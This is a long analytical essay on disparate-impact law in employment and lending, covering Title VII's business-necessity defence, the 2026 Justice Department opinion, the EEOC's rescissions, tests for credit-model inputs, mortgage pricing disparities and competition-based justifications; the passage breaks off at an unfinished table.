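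There is a good practical case for the *Wards Cove* test. Strict validation suits jobs with countable output, which many jobs lack. A law firm may sensibly prefer applicants who write well even if it cannot say how many weaker writers would have failed at the job. A lenient test of justification also need not allow every useful practice, because the plaintiff can still win at the last step by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose.

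### The pull towards quotas

The argument that has most influenced judges is that an employer that can't defend a useful test may adopt a hidden quota. The delivery company needs 50 workers and gets 45 satisfactory ones with its test, but 37 or 38 without it. If it keeps the test and quietly reserves half the places for each sex, it hires 25 men who scored 4, all 15 women who scored 4, and 10 women who scored 3. Assuming men and women with the same score do equally well, it can expect 44 satisfactory workers, one fewer than with the test alone and six or seven more than with no test. Title VII forbids the quota, but a company that hides it avoids the cost of validation and probably the lawsuit.

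A quota protects an employer less reliably than this suggests. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), Black candidates passed a written examination at 68% of the white rate. The state then promoted 22.9% of the Black candidates and 13.5% of the white ones. The Supreme Court held that the balanced result was not a defence, because the Black candidates who failed had still faced a barrier the state might be unable to justify. Plaintiffs' lawyers tend to notice unbalanced workforces first, though, so an employer has some reason to keep its totals balanced.

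The best-known example of an employer reacting to racial differences in test results is New Haven, Connecticut. In 2003, 118 firefighters took examinations for promotion to lieutenant or captain. On the lieutenant's examination, 25 of 43 white candidates passed, compared with 6 of 19 Black and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates, for adverse impact ratios of 0.54 and 0.34. The city had 15 vacancies and had to choose among the top scorers for each, so it could not have promoted any Black candidates immediately. Some firefighters threatened to sue if the city used the results, and others threatened to sue if it did not. The city discarded the results, and 17 white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued for disparate treatment.

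The firefighters won by five votes to four in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that an employer may not throw out exam results because of race unless it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. New Haven's only evidence was the racial disparity in the results. Its consultants had interviewed officers and ridden with them to learn what the jobs involved, and nobody had shown that an equally valid alternative was available.

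*Ricci* only partly supports the argument about quotas. Fear of liability did lead New Haven to discard examination results because of the race of those who passed. But according to the Court, the city could have defended the results under existing law, so it had underestimated its defence. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg thought the defence much weaker. The city had given the written part 60% of the marks because a union contract required it, and had not studied whether the jobs called for that weighting. In 2011 an appeals court allowed a Black firefighter to sue over the weighting, so New Haven had some reason to fear liability.

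Justice Antonin Scalia, writing only for himself, added that the Court would eventually have to decide whether disparate-impact liability is compatible with equal protection. He suggested that it might survive as a way to "smoke out" intentional discrimination. The Justice Department based its 2026 position on that suggestion.

### The compromise of 1991

Congress responded to *Wards Cove* long before *Ricci*. An early version of the civil-rights bill of 1990 required a practice to be "essential to effective job performance". The version that passed required it to be significantly related to successful job performance. President George H. W. Bush called it a quota bill and vetoed it, and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding the veto. His administration's draft borrowed from *Beazer* and would have allowed a practice that significantly served an employer's legitimate goals, even if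 those goals did not require it.

Neither definition became law. The Civil Rights Act of 1991, which Bush signed that November, leaves business necessity undefined but changes much of the procedure around it.

| | *Wards Cove* (1989) | Civil Rights Act of 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must persuade the court on the justification | The plaintiff | The employer |
| What the justification must be | The practice significantly serves legitimate goals | The practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity" |
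| What the plaintiff must challenge | A specific practice | A specific practice, or the whole process if nobody can separate its parts |
| Which law governs alternatives | The decision itself | The law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before the decision |

An interpretive memorandum agreed on by both sides repeats almost word for word the Act's instruction to follow *Griggs* and the other Supreme Court decisions before *Wards Cove*. The Act also forbids courts to use anything else as legislative history on business necessity, which was meant to stop either side from filling the record with its own reading. Bush nevertheless told the executive branch to follow an analysis by Republican senators that took a narrower view of what the Act had changed.

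Congress sent courts back to the earlier decisions, but those decisions conflict, so the argument continued. The Supreme Court required necessity in *Dothard* and accepted less in *Beazer*, while *Griggs* can support either reading. Those who favour deference also cite Judge Weis's point in *Lanning* that Congress replaced "required by" with "consistent with". Advocates of a stricter test rely on the Act's finding that *Wards Cove* had weakened civil-rights protection, which would be odd if Congress meant to keep that case's standard of justification.

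The Act therefore leaves room for a moderately deferential reading based on *Beazer*, but it is much harder to read it as setting a standard weaker than the one in *Wards Cove*. The words "job related for the position in question" are also a problem for an employer that relies on cost alone, because a low price may serve the business but is unrelated to the position. A cheap test that predicts nothing about the work should fail this part of the defence, however leniently a court reads "business necessity".

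The cannery workers themselves gained nothing from the Act. Congress exempted old cases in terms that fitted theirs, and the companies eventually won.

### The opinion of 9 June 2026

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advises the executive branch on the law. In February 2026 Andrea Lucas, who chairs the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), asked the office whether Title VII's disparate-impact provisions were constitutional as the commission interpreted them. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the office concluded that they were not.

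The office starts from the rule that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment, not equal outcomes. It reasons that because the government may not discriminate by race, it may not pressure private employers to do so. The office adds that nearly every job requirement disadvantages one protected group or another, so if employers must meet a demanding standard to justify those effects, many will adjust their decisions by race to avoid being sued. The Uniform Guidelines treat a selection procedure with an adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it. The office concludes that this amounts to a "qualified racial-proportionality mandate".

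The office does not conclude that the statute is void. Under the principle of constitutional avoidance, lawyers choose a reading that raises no serious constitutional doubt if the text fairly allows one. The office finds such a reading in Scalia's suggestion. Under that reading, an employer would be liable only where the circumstances show a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, but the plaintiff would not have to prove what anyone was thinking.

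The office takes *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 decision on the Voting Rights Act, as its model. Congress had amended section 2 of that Act to forbid discriminatory results, and courts had read it broadly for decades. The Supreme Court held that section 2 creates liability only where the circumstances support "a strong inference that intentional discrimination occurred". The office thinks Title VII needs the same kind of updating. It also quotes *Allen v. Milligan*, an unsigned decision of 2 June 2026 in a dispute over Alabama's voting districts, on the need to resolve the tension between such claims and a colour-blind Constitution. The office replaced some of the Court's words with "disparate-impact" and "Title VII" in brackets to make the quotation fit.

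Three corrections follow, and the office regards all of them as essential:

1. Business necessity becomes a low bar. An employer need only show that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks, SAT scores and high-school graduation requirements are presumptively job related, and only a practice with no plausible connection to the job can create liability.
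2. The plaintiff must show, from the first pleading onwards, that the particular practice caused the disparity and that outside factors or the employer's other practices did not.
3. The plaintiff must prove that an available alternative would have less disparate impact and be equally effective. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer's own assessment stands.

The office then applies this reading to the Guidelines. It counts 34 "essential" items that an employer must document for a criterion-related validation study, and finds that the statute requires nothing so burdensome. It also condemns the EEOC's separate guidelines on affirmative action for encouraging racial preferences.

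The constitutional concern is serious. The Supreme Court warned in *Inclusive Communities* that disparate-impact liability without safeguards could lead to quotas. But the first correction has little support in employment law. "Convenient" comes from *M'Culloch v. Maryland* (1819), where Chief Justice John Marshall was interpreting the powers of Congress. Under *Wards Cove*, a practice had to serve the employer's goals in a significant way, and an insubstantial justification was not enough. On the office's account, then, Congress rejected *Wards Cove* for favouring employers and enacted a standard that favours them more. The presumption of job-relatedness also fits badly with a statute that makes the employer "demonstrate" its defence.

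The two requirements that *Griggs* struck down, a high-school diploma and an aptitude test, are on the office's list of presumptively valid practices. The office answers that Duke Power's segregated jobs and the timing of its tests pointed to a serious risk of hidden intent. That could explain the result in *Griggs* but not the reasoning, because Burger ruled for the workers without finding a discriminatory purpose.

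Cost would matter far more under this test than under *Wards Cove*. An employer that chose a screening model because it was cheap could defend the choice as convenient, and would win at this step as long as the model had some plausible connection to the work.

### Who has to follow it

The Justice Department announced that businesses could use such tests "without fear of violating Title VII" merely because outcomes differ between groups. This overstates what the opinion can do. The National Women's Law Center, an advocacy group, explains in *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the "Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability"* that the opinion affects only executive agencies. Courts remain bound by the statute and the Supreme Court's decisions, and workers can still sue. The centre notes that in March 2026 a federal court in California, in *Rise Economy v. Vought*, rejected the Office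 of Legal Counsel's reading of a different statute, on how the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is funded.

A group of former EEOC officials and practitioners replied on 1 July. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), they argue that Title VII has never been limited to intentional discrimination, because since 1964 it has also forbidden practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities. They object that the office relies on an opinion no other justice joined and offers no evidence that employers feel pressed to decide by race. They also warn that employers might take the office's opinion as permission to use unvalidated AI screening tools. Charlotte Burrows, a former EEOC chair and one of the group, returned to this point in September. Her *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) applies the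 same test to a machine that scores résumés as to any other screening device, which is whether it measures what the job requires.

Both replies distinguish *Callais*. NWLC stresses that it concerned voting and the Fifteenth Amendment, while the former officials stress that it arose from the deliberate drawing of districts by race. The distinction is sound, but the Supreme Court may not accept it. A majority that read one results-based statute as a test for hidden intent could read another the same way, so the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion may predict future law better than it describes present law. On *Wards Cove*, NWLC slightly overstates the point when it writes that Congress rejected the decision's holding. The 1991 Act reversed the burden of persuasion but, as the Office of Legal Counsel points out, kept the general rule that a plaintiff must identify a specific practice.

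The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson argue in a reply that the office misdescribes how the standard of proof works and misreads the statute's text and purpose. The abstract of their reply appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026).

After the opinion came out, the law firm Epstein Becker Green reported that no court had yet addressed the office's reading. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have adopted or rejected it. Law360's *Employment Authority* describes a disparate-impact case headed to the Supreme Court that could affect employment law, so the Court may reach the subject through that case.

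### What the EEOC has withdrawn

The EEOC had already stopped pursuing disparate-impact cases in 2025, after the President's executive order. On 30 June 2026 it voted to rescind its affirmative-action guidelines. On 28 October it rescinded its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records with immediate effect, and it announced the decision the next day. That guidance had warned employers that screening out people with criminal records could have an unlawful disparate impact.

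The commission also wants to collect less of the data that reveals disparities. In July it voted two to one to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers count their workers by race and sex. *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026) reports that the commission argued the requirement might promote discrimination rather than reduce it. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the dissenting commissioner, Kalpana Kotagal, defended the data as useful for disparate-impact analysis, and Lucas responded by citing the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion.

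The Uniform Guidelines have lasted longer. The law firm Ogletree Deakins explains that the EEOC has split the Guidelines' rescission into two rules. The commission planned to issue the final version of the first, which removes the guidance on validation, in November 2026, with effect from January 2027. The second, on record-keeping, must first go through public comment. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the commission has sent a proposed rescission to the White House for review, but no final rule had appeared by early December.

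Even a final rule would cover only the EEOC's part in the Guidelines, which four agencies adopted together. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, separately removed the Guidelines from its own hiring regulations, citing the June opinion. The change took effect on 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. OPM still requires federal agencies to base their selection methods on a sound job analysis.

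For private employers, rescission would be a mixed benefit. They would no longer have to produce the documentation that the Office of Legal Counsel finds so burdensome. But they would still have to prove in court that a test is job related and, as Ogletree Deakins points out, would lose an officially approved way of doing so. Courts may keep using the Guidelines' principles, some of which come from Supreme Court decisions such as *Albemarle*, so an employer that throws away its validation records could lose its best evidence.

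## Whether profit justifies a lending practice, or only credit risk

Under Title VII, an employer must show that its practice relates to the job. Lending involves no job, so courts and regulators have to decide what a lending practice should relate to instead. On the broader of two views, a lender can justify a disparity by any real profit motive, and on the narrower one, only by its need to predict who will repay. Most credit scores are justifiable on either view, because lenders make money from people who repay. The two views give different results when a lender can earn more from some borrowers than from others who are equally likely to repay.

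### The old federal standard

Until the CFPB removed the effects test in 2026, Regulation B offered support for both sides. The regulation applied the test to "a creditor's determination of creditworthiness", which suggests that creditworthiness mattered most. The official commentary, which the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) reproduces, was broader and required a "legitimate business need". Earning more money is a business need, and the phrase is not limited to avoiding defaults. But in the commentary's own example, a minimum income requirement for an overdraft line of credit would probably be lawful if it had a demonstrable relationship to creditworthiness.

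Ritter (2012) wrote in *Do We Still Need the Equal Credit Opportunity Act?*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, that courts applying the regulation required a practice to be related to creditworthiness and also to serve a legitimate and necessary business objective.

Ten federal agencies, including the Justice Department, HUD and the main banking regulators, said in a joint *Policy Statement on Discrimination in Lending* (Federal Register, 1994) that the factors relevant to a lender's justification "could include cost and profitability". The justification had to be "manifest" and could not be "hypothetical or speculative". The agencies did not explain how much cost or profit was enough, or whether either could justify a practice without some link to repayment. They meant the statement to guide their own enforcement, and it gave private parties no rights. It was still influential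 in 2024, when the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's *Fair Lending Laws and Regulations* acknowledged that the overview in the agency's examiners' manual was adapted from it.

In one of the agencies' examples, a lender refuses to make home loans below $60,000, which disproportionately excludes minority applicants because of their incomes or house values in their areas. The agencies wrote only that the lender would have to justify the policy. Suppose servicing a mortgage of any size costs the lender $250 a year, and it earns 0.5% of the balance annually. It makes $50 a year on a $60,000 loan, breaks even at $50,000 and loses $50 a year at $40,000. If cost counts as a justification, the lender has a good case for a $50,000 minimum and a weaker one for $60,000, which excludes some profitable loans. If only credit risk counts, it has no case for either minimum, because someone borrowing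 $40,000 may be certain to repay.

In the agencies' other example, a lender uses gross income without distinguishing taxable from untaxed income. This understates what many elderly and disabled applicants can afford, since they are more likely to have untaxed income. The agencies doubted that business necessity "compelled" the policy, which is a much stricter standard than "profitability" suggests. The lender could also avoid the problem by adjusting untaxed income upwards. The civil-rights lawyer Stephen Hayes writes in New America's *Why "Disparate Impact" Is Good for Business* that lenders now make this adjustment, and that it has improved their accuracy and brought in more qualified borrowers.

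Hayes also gives an example of a justification that had become speculative. Some lenders refused all loans on row houses because fraudsters in certain areas had used inflated appraisals to resell them at a profit. The bans excluded many qualified applicants in mostly Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods, and lenders kept the bans after the fraud was no longer a major concern. Even if profit can justify a lending practice, a lender would need current evidence of losses to defend such a ban.

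In a critique of the agencies' 1994 statement, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, asks what a "business necessity" must be necessary for. If a practice must be necessary for the business to survive, hardly any lending practice qualifies. The agencies avoided that result by mentioning profitability. But lenders rarely keep a practice they believe to be unprofitable, so if any profit is enough, the defence covers almost every practice except those that lenders wrongly believe to be profitable.

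For housing loans, supporters of the broad view can cite a more authoritative text, *Inclusive Communities*, in which the Supreme Court explained that disparate-impact liability has limits so that businesses can make "practical business choices and profit-related decisions". But the Court was describing the doctrine in general terms and did not decide that every profitable practice is lawful.

### Creditworthiness as the only target

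*Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse, Stanton and Wallace, 2022) interprets fair-lending law as prohibiting credit decisions that disparately affect minority borrowers on the basis of characteristics unrelated to creditworthiness. A federal court gave this view some support in *A.B. & S. Auto Service v. South Shore Bank of Chicago* (1997), writing that a lender must show that its practice has a "manifest relationship to the creditworthiness of the applicant". The court adapted this wording from *Griggs*, replacing the job with creditworthiness. Because the bank won, the court did not have to decide whether some other business reason could justify a practice unrelated to repayment.

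The four authors have turned the principle into a procedure that they call the input accountability test. A lender, regulator or court would apply it to each piece of information in a model:

1. Define the target, meaning the quality that the law allows the lender to look for. In lending, the target is creditworthiness.
2. Using records of past borrowers, estimate how far the target explains the input. In symbols, input = *a* × target + remainder, where the data determine *a*.
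3. Check whether the remainder is correlated with race, sex or another protected trait.
4. If it is, remove the input from the model, even if it helps to predict repayment.

The key step is the third, which allows an input to differ between racial groups because their creditworthiness differs, but rejects an input that differs by race among equally creditworthy people.

For example, suppose a lender wants to use the number of years an applicant has kept the same phone number. It has records of 1,000 borrowers and, for simplicity, treats repayment as the measure of creditworthiness. The table gives the average number of years.

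| | White borrowers | Black borrowers | All borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaid | 6.5 (720 people) | 4.5 (240 people) | 6.0 (960 people) |
| Defaulted | 4.5 (20 people) | 3.5 (20 people) | 4.0 (40 people) |

The input has some predictive value, since people who repaid had kept their numbers for 6 years on average and people who defaulted for 4. The second step uses those averages as its predictions for everyone in each group. White borrowers had kept their numbers for half a year longer than predicted on average, and Black borrowers for about 1.4 years less. If that difference is too large to be chance, the input fails. Black borrowers who repaid had kept their numbers for 4.5 years on average, which makes them look more like defaulters than like other people who repaid.

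The lender could try to correct the input by adding race to the model. The paper advises against this, because scoring people differently by race is disparate treatment. It accepts that removing an input may reduce accuracy somewhat, and argues that discrimination law has long required accepting such losses.

The test needs a good measure of creditworthiness, and repayment is a flawed one because it depends partly on luck. Suppose a lender knew every borrower's true chance of default, which is 2% for a safer group and 10% for everyone else. The safer group includes 80% of white borrowers but only half of Black borrowers. Among those who repaid, the average chance of default would be about 3.5% for white borrowers and 5.8% for Black borrowers, so a perfect measure of risk would fail the test if the lender used repayment as the target. The paper treats creditworthiness instead as a hidden quality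 that depends on things like income, income growth and wealth, and warns that errors in measuring it can also hide bias. But a lender that could measure creditworthiness precisely would have little need for phone records. With millions of records, even a trivial correlation will also be statistically significant, so somebody has to decide how much correlation is tolerable.

### What mortgage borrowers paid

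In their mortgage study, Bartlett and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by looking at loans on which the lender bears little credit risk. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, buy mortgages from lenders and guarantee investors against default, for a fee based on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a government agency, insures other mortgages. Because others cover most of the loss if a borrower defaults, the risk of default gives a lender little reason to charge different rates to two borrowers in the same risk category.

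The lender does keep some risk, because it may have to take back a loan it has sold if it documented the loan badly (Gillis 2025, *"Price Discrimination" Discrimination*).

The study covers loans from 2009 to 2015 and from 2018 to 2019. Latino and Black borrowers paid significantly higher rates than other borrowers of equivalent risk on both FHA loans and loans for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, particularly in neighbourhoods with many minority residents. The estimated total cost to minority borrowers was over $450 million a year. Online "FinTech" lenders had disparities similar to other lenders' on loans for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but smaller ones on FHA loans in the earlier period and on FHA refinancing in the later one. Automation did not remove the gap, though it may have narrowed it in part of the market.

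The gap is small for each borrower. The National Bureau of Economic Research's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending* summarises an earlier version of the study, which put the gap at 7.9 basis points (0.079 percentage points) on home-purchase loans, or about $158 in the first year of a $200,000 loan. This estimate doesn't correspond to the published version's $450 million total.

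Other economists doubt that minority borrowers pay more overall. Hollier (2020), in *Economists Say Mortgage Discrimination is Overblown*, reports that Federal Reserve economists found an interest-rate gap of only 2 to 3 basis points. They also found that Black and Hispanic borrowers paid fewer points (upfront fees paid in return for a lower rate), which offset the gap. A difference in interest rates is therefore weak evidence of a difference in price unless the study also accounts for points.

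If part of the gap is real, default risk explains it poorly, because the lenders had passed most of that risk on. Bartlett and his co-authors think lenders charge more to borrowers who are less likely to compare offers.

### Borrowers who do not shop around

Economists use the term "price discrimination" for setting prices by what each customer will accept. The practice can have a disparate impact even though the term doesn't refer to race or sex. Gillis explains that this is a particular danger in lending because borrowers may accept a high rate when they need cash urgently or know little about loans, whereas the airline passengers who pay the most are often the wealthiest. Some borrowers live where few lenders operate, or have been turned down so often that they take the first offer.

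Suppose the hypothetical lender, which makes 50,000 loans a year with Model A, buys a second score that predicts which borrowers won't shop around. It then charges the 10,000 borrowers with the highest scores an extra $100. They include 7,500 white borrowers (17% of the lender's white borrowers) and 2,500 Black borrowers (37% of its Black borrowers), so a Black borrower is about twice as likely to pay extra. If nobody goes elsewhere and defaults stay the same, the lender earns another $1 million a year, or 10% of its profit.

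On the broad view, this lender has a strong defence, because its gain is neither hypothetical nor speculative and businesses of every kind charge what customers will pay. On the narrow view, the score fails at the first step of the input test, however well it works, because it is not designed to measure credit risk. The lender cannot defend the score by showing that Model A, which decides who gets a loan, predicts default well.

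Gillis, however, also treats price matching as price discrimination, because a lender that cuts its rate for customers who bring in a rival's offer charges everyone else more. If white borrowers bring in more offers, the narrow view would rule out an ordinary discount that encourages people to shop around. Supporters of that view could answer that borrowers who have learned to expect rejection shop less, so a lender that profits from their reluctance also profits from past discrimination. That argument is stronger against a score designed to find such borrowers than against an advertised discount open to anyone.

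### The mark-up cases

Courts came close to deciding the question in lawsuits over discretionary mark-ups. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many mortgage lenders calculated a rate from objective measures of risk and then let brokers or loan officers add to it. A borrower whose risk-based rate was 6% might pay 6.5%, or extra points and fees. Because the lender had already priced the risk, it could not easily defend the mark-up as a further measure of that risk.

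Plaintiffs would have struggled to prove what each broker intended. *The Rise and Potential Fall of Disparate Impact Lending Litigation* observes that unconscious bias in discretionary decisions can escape traditional civil-rights scrutiny, which made disparate-impact claims attractive.

In 2007 Black borrowers sued the mortgage lender Countrywide. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Miller v. Countrywide*, they alleged that its policy of allowing subjective surcharges made Black applicants more likely to pay higher rates and fees than similar white applicants. They conceded that creditworthiness might explain part of the gap. Countrywide asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the borrowers had not identified a specific policy, but Judge Nancy Gertner refused in July 2008. She also rejected Countrywide's argument that market forces explained the disparity,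 noting that earlier courts had refused to let lenders use that argument to defend subjective pricing unrelated to creditworthiness.

A federal court in Illinois reasoned similarly in *Chavers v. Option One Mortgage Corporation* (2008). Option One argued that the plaintiffs were attacking its whole pricing system. The court answered that they were challenging only the subjective charges, and let the claims continue under both the Fair Housing Act and the credit statute. In 2010, a California court went further in *Ramirez v. GreenPoint Mortgage Funding* and allowed minority borrowers to sue as a class over similar mark-ups.

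These were early victories. The judges had decided only that the plaintiffs would have a claim if their allegations were true or, where they certified a class, that the plaintiffs could sue together. In 2011 the Supreme Court made it much harder to certify a class in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*, a case about women's pay and promotion, by holding that leaving decisions to local managers is not by itself a common policy that a class can challenge. Inside Mortgage Finance's *U.S. District Court Sides with Lender in Disparate Impact Case* (2012) reports that a Massachusetts court then broke up a class of African-American borrowers who were suing Option One over brokers' charges. The Countrywide suit had moved to a federal court in Kentucky, which refused to certify a class, and an appeals court upheld the refusal in 2013.

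The Justice Department did better when Countrywide agreed in December 2011 to pay $335 million to settle the department's claims, some of which concerned discretionary mark-ups. But a settlement does not create a precedent, and none of these private cases produced a final judgment on whether profit can justify a mark-up. The private cases support the narrow view mainly through the arguments that judges allowed plaintiffs to make.

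A score that sets mark-ups automatically would remove one difficulty that plaintiffs faced in *Dukes*, where thousands of managers had made separate decisions. A lender that applies one score to all its customers has a single policy, and its records will show what each customer paid.

### Price, prepayment and servicing

Lenders can reply that nobody can separate credit risk from revenue so neatly. The hypothetical lender would lose about $160, on average, on a loan to someone with a 10% chance of default. Charging that person $160 more would cover that loss if the chance of default stayed at 10%, but a more expensive loan is harder to repay. If the higher price raises the chance of default to 11%, the lender loses another $60 on average and has to raise the price again. The borrower's risk depends on the price, so the lender cannot measure the risk without choosing a price. Gillis uses the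 same effect to argue against price discrimination, since a mark-up unrelated to risk can itself cause defaults.

A lender may also want to predict prepayment, for reasons unrelated to default. A borrower who pays off a mortgage early deprives the lender or investor of future interest, usually when rates have fallen and the money will earn less elsewhere. But prepayment risk is a poor justification for charging minority borrowers more. *Mortgage Prepayment, Race, and Monetary Policy*, a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, finds that Black and Hispanic borrowers pay interest rates over 50 basis points higher than white borrowers on mortgages insured by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, mainly because white borrowers are more likely to refinance or move when rates fall. A large gap would develop even if everyone started with the same rate. Borrowers who keep paying an above-market rate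 are more valuable to whoever holds the loan, so a lender that priced for prepayment alone would offer them a lower rate at the start.

Servicing costs are the lender's best example of why profit should count as a justification. The company that refuses mortgages below $50,000 because it would lose money on them isn't exploiting anyone, and a rule that ignored its costs would require it to lend at a loss. Gillis also recognises that servicing, prepayment and verifying an applicant's information can make some loans more expensive to provide.

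These examples are good reasons to let a lender cite more than default risk, but they do not justify charging borrowers more because those borrowers are unlikely to shop around. Economists commonly define price discrimination as selling similar goods at prices that are in different ratios to their marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. A court could use that definition to distinguish borrowers who cost more to serve from those who are merely willing to pay more. It would need the lender's cost records, because otherwise the lender could attribute any mark-up to extra servicing costs.

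Gillis criticises the law for treating price discrimination as either wholly lawful or wholly unlawful, and says that regulators and litigants have moved between the two views. She would use the federal laws against unfair, deceptive and abusive practices to weigh the size of the disparity against the legitimacy of the pricing strategy. A court could then treat a modest price-matching discount more leniently than a score that picks out desperate borrowers, but lenders would be less certain what they may charge. These laws do not depend on the effects test, so the CFPB's new rule leaves them in place, although an agency would have to be willing to use them this way.

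If only creditworthiness can justify a practice, the lender comparing Models A and B may cite Model B's $300,000 in extra defaults but not its $50,000 in running costs, because a model's price is unrelated to whether borrowers will repay. If cost and profitability also count, the lender may cite the full $350,000.

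## Whether competition makes a cheaper practice necessary

If a lender may cite the full $350,000 that Model B would cost, it can also argue that competition forces it to keep Model A, because a rival using Model A would otherwise undercut it. This argument could be turned into a legal standard in two ways. Under the survival standard, a practice is necessary only if the firm could not stay in business without it. Ian Ayres, an economist and law professor at Yale, has proposed a competitive conduct standard. It would let a firm defend a practice by the returns a competitive market would allow, but not by profit from market power, the ability to keep prices above the competitive level.

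### A standard with few defenders

The survival standard takes "necessity" literally. Critics of strict tests mention something like it more often than judges apply it. In *Wards Cove*, for example, Justice White worried that almost no employer could prove a practice indispensable. The main definitions Congress considered in 1990 and 1991 referred to job performance or an employer's legitimate goals, not to bankruptcy.

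No leading disparate-impact decision makes the defendant prove that it would fail without the challenged practice. The Second Circuit came fairly close in *United States v. Bethlehem Steel* (1971), a case about seniority at a steel plant, when it wrote, "Necessity connotes an irresistible demand." But the seniority system had to be essential to the plant's safety and efficiency, and the court did not ask whether Bethlehem would close without it. *Robinson*, *Dothard* and *Lanning* also concern the work and not the employer's solvency.

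*UAW v. Johnson Controls* (1991) was a disparate-treatment case about a battery maker that kept fertile women out of jobs involving lead. The Supreme Court held that the extra cost of employing women could not justify excluding them, but left open a case in which that cost would threaten the employer's survival. Treating survival as a possible exception to a rule that otherwise disregards cost is easier to defend than making it the test for every practice.

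Neither competition standard has much support in credit cases. According to *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination* (2025), creditworthiness is the only business objective that courts have accepted as justifying disparities in lending.

### Why every saving can look necessary

In a perfectly competitive market, lenders offer identical loans, borrowers know every price, and anyone can start a lender. The price of a loan then just covers a lender's costs, including a normal return, which is what its investors could earn elsewhere at the same risk. If only one lender switches to Model B, its costs rise by $7 a loan, but it cannot charge $7 more because its borrowers would leave. If it absorbs the cost, its investors earn less than they could elsewhere and gradually withdraw their money. Even an extra 50 cents a loan would eventually drive the lender out, though more slowly.

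In a market this competitive, any practice that saves money passes the survival standard, even though it sounds like the strictest test. Where competition is weak, almost no practice passes. A lender with no serious rivals could survive without a credit model if its margins were large enough to cover the extra defaults. The result depends on the market and hardly at all on how useful the practice is or how many people it excludes.

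The argument also depends on only one lender switching. If the law required every lender to use a model like B, and their costs were similar, each would pay about $7 more per loan and raise its price by about $7. On a one-year, $10,000 loan, that is 0.07 percentage points of interest. A few people would borrow less and the industry might shrink slightly, but no lender would lose customers to a rival for complying. Borrowers would pay most of the extra cost of Model B.

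The law does not affect all rivals equally. Title VII exempts employers with fewer than 15 workers. Plaintiffs usually sue one firm at a time, and a rival with different applicants may show no disparity even if it uses the same model. A ruling against one lender makes it riskier for others to keep similar models, but the first defendant could be at a disadvantage for years. Three years of Model B would cost the hypothetical lender $1.05 million before its rivals paid anything. That is a good reason to enforce the law more evenly or to give the first defendant time to change, but a weaker reason to let the whole industry keep the practice.

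Alexander (2013), in *Disparate Impact*, defines disparate impact as the use of an inefficient employment test that falls disproportionately on certain groups. Under that definition, competition would correct much of the problem, because employers with better tests would hire better workers and take business from the rest. Applied to lending, the definition would not cover Model A, which is both cheaper and more accurate than Model B. Alexander also rejects three possible reasons for allowing disparate-impact claims: exposing hidden intent, the unfairness of unequal effects and the unfairness of inefficient job requirements. But his definition fits Title VII poorly, because an employer with an efficient test can still lose if it refuses a less discriminatory alternative.

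### Profit from market power

Ayres set out his standard in *Market Power and Inequality*, a 2007 article in the California Law Review. Gillis quotes his argument that a firm should not be able to defend a practice by pointing to "supra-competitive profits" (profits above the competitive level) that it owes to market power.

This would prevent the hypothetical lender from using the $1 million a year it earns from its $100 surcharge on people who don't shop around as a justification. The surcharge earns that money only because those borrowers do not compare offers. If they did, rivals could undercut the surcharge until nothing was left. The lender could still cite the $350,000 it saves by using Model A, because a lender in a competitive market would want that saving too. On this reading, Ayres's standard is broader than the creditworthiness-only position, since it lets a lender cite operating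 costs, but narrower than a defence based on any profit.

Ayres applied similar reasoning to brokers' mark-ups in *The Rise and Potential Fall of Disparate Impact Lending Litigation*, a chapter he wrote with Gary Klein and Jeffrey West. They argue that a lender could be liable for letting brokers charge rates above the competitive level, even if only the brokers knew the borrowers' race.

Alan White, another law professor whom Gillis quotes, would limit business necessity to pricing based on cost and "exclude price adjustments that exploit market failures". This may cover more than market power, because a market with many lenders can still fail if borrowers cannot compare them. Gillis thinks this is common in consumer credit. Lenders already adjust prices for risk, so borrowers struggle to see when they are also paying more for another reason, and even a lender with a small market share can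 take advantage of this. She cites a study of mortgages that compared similar borrowers with similar loans. The gap between the tenth and ninetieth percentiles of the rates they paid was 54 basis points, worth about $6,500 on a $250,000 loan. A court applying Ayres's standard should therefore ask whether borrowers could realistically find a better offer, which it cannot learn by counting the lenders in the market.

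Another, simpler argument is that a firm earning more than a competitive return can bear the cost of the alternative and stay in business, so the saving isn't necessary. This goes further than the sentence Gillis quotes, because a profitable firm's saving would then be unnecessary even if it had nothing to do with market power.

### A rich lender and a poor one

Whether a profit of $10 million exceeds a competitive return depends on how much the owners have invested. The table assumes that they could earn 10% a year on other investments of similar risk. In the last column, the lender makes only $200,000 a year under Model A.

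| | $60 million invested | $100 million invested | $60 million invested |
|---|---|---|---|
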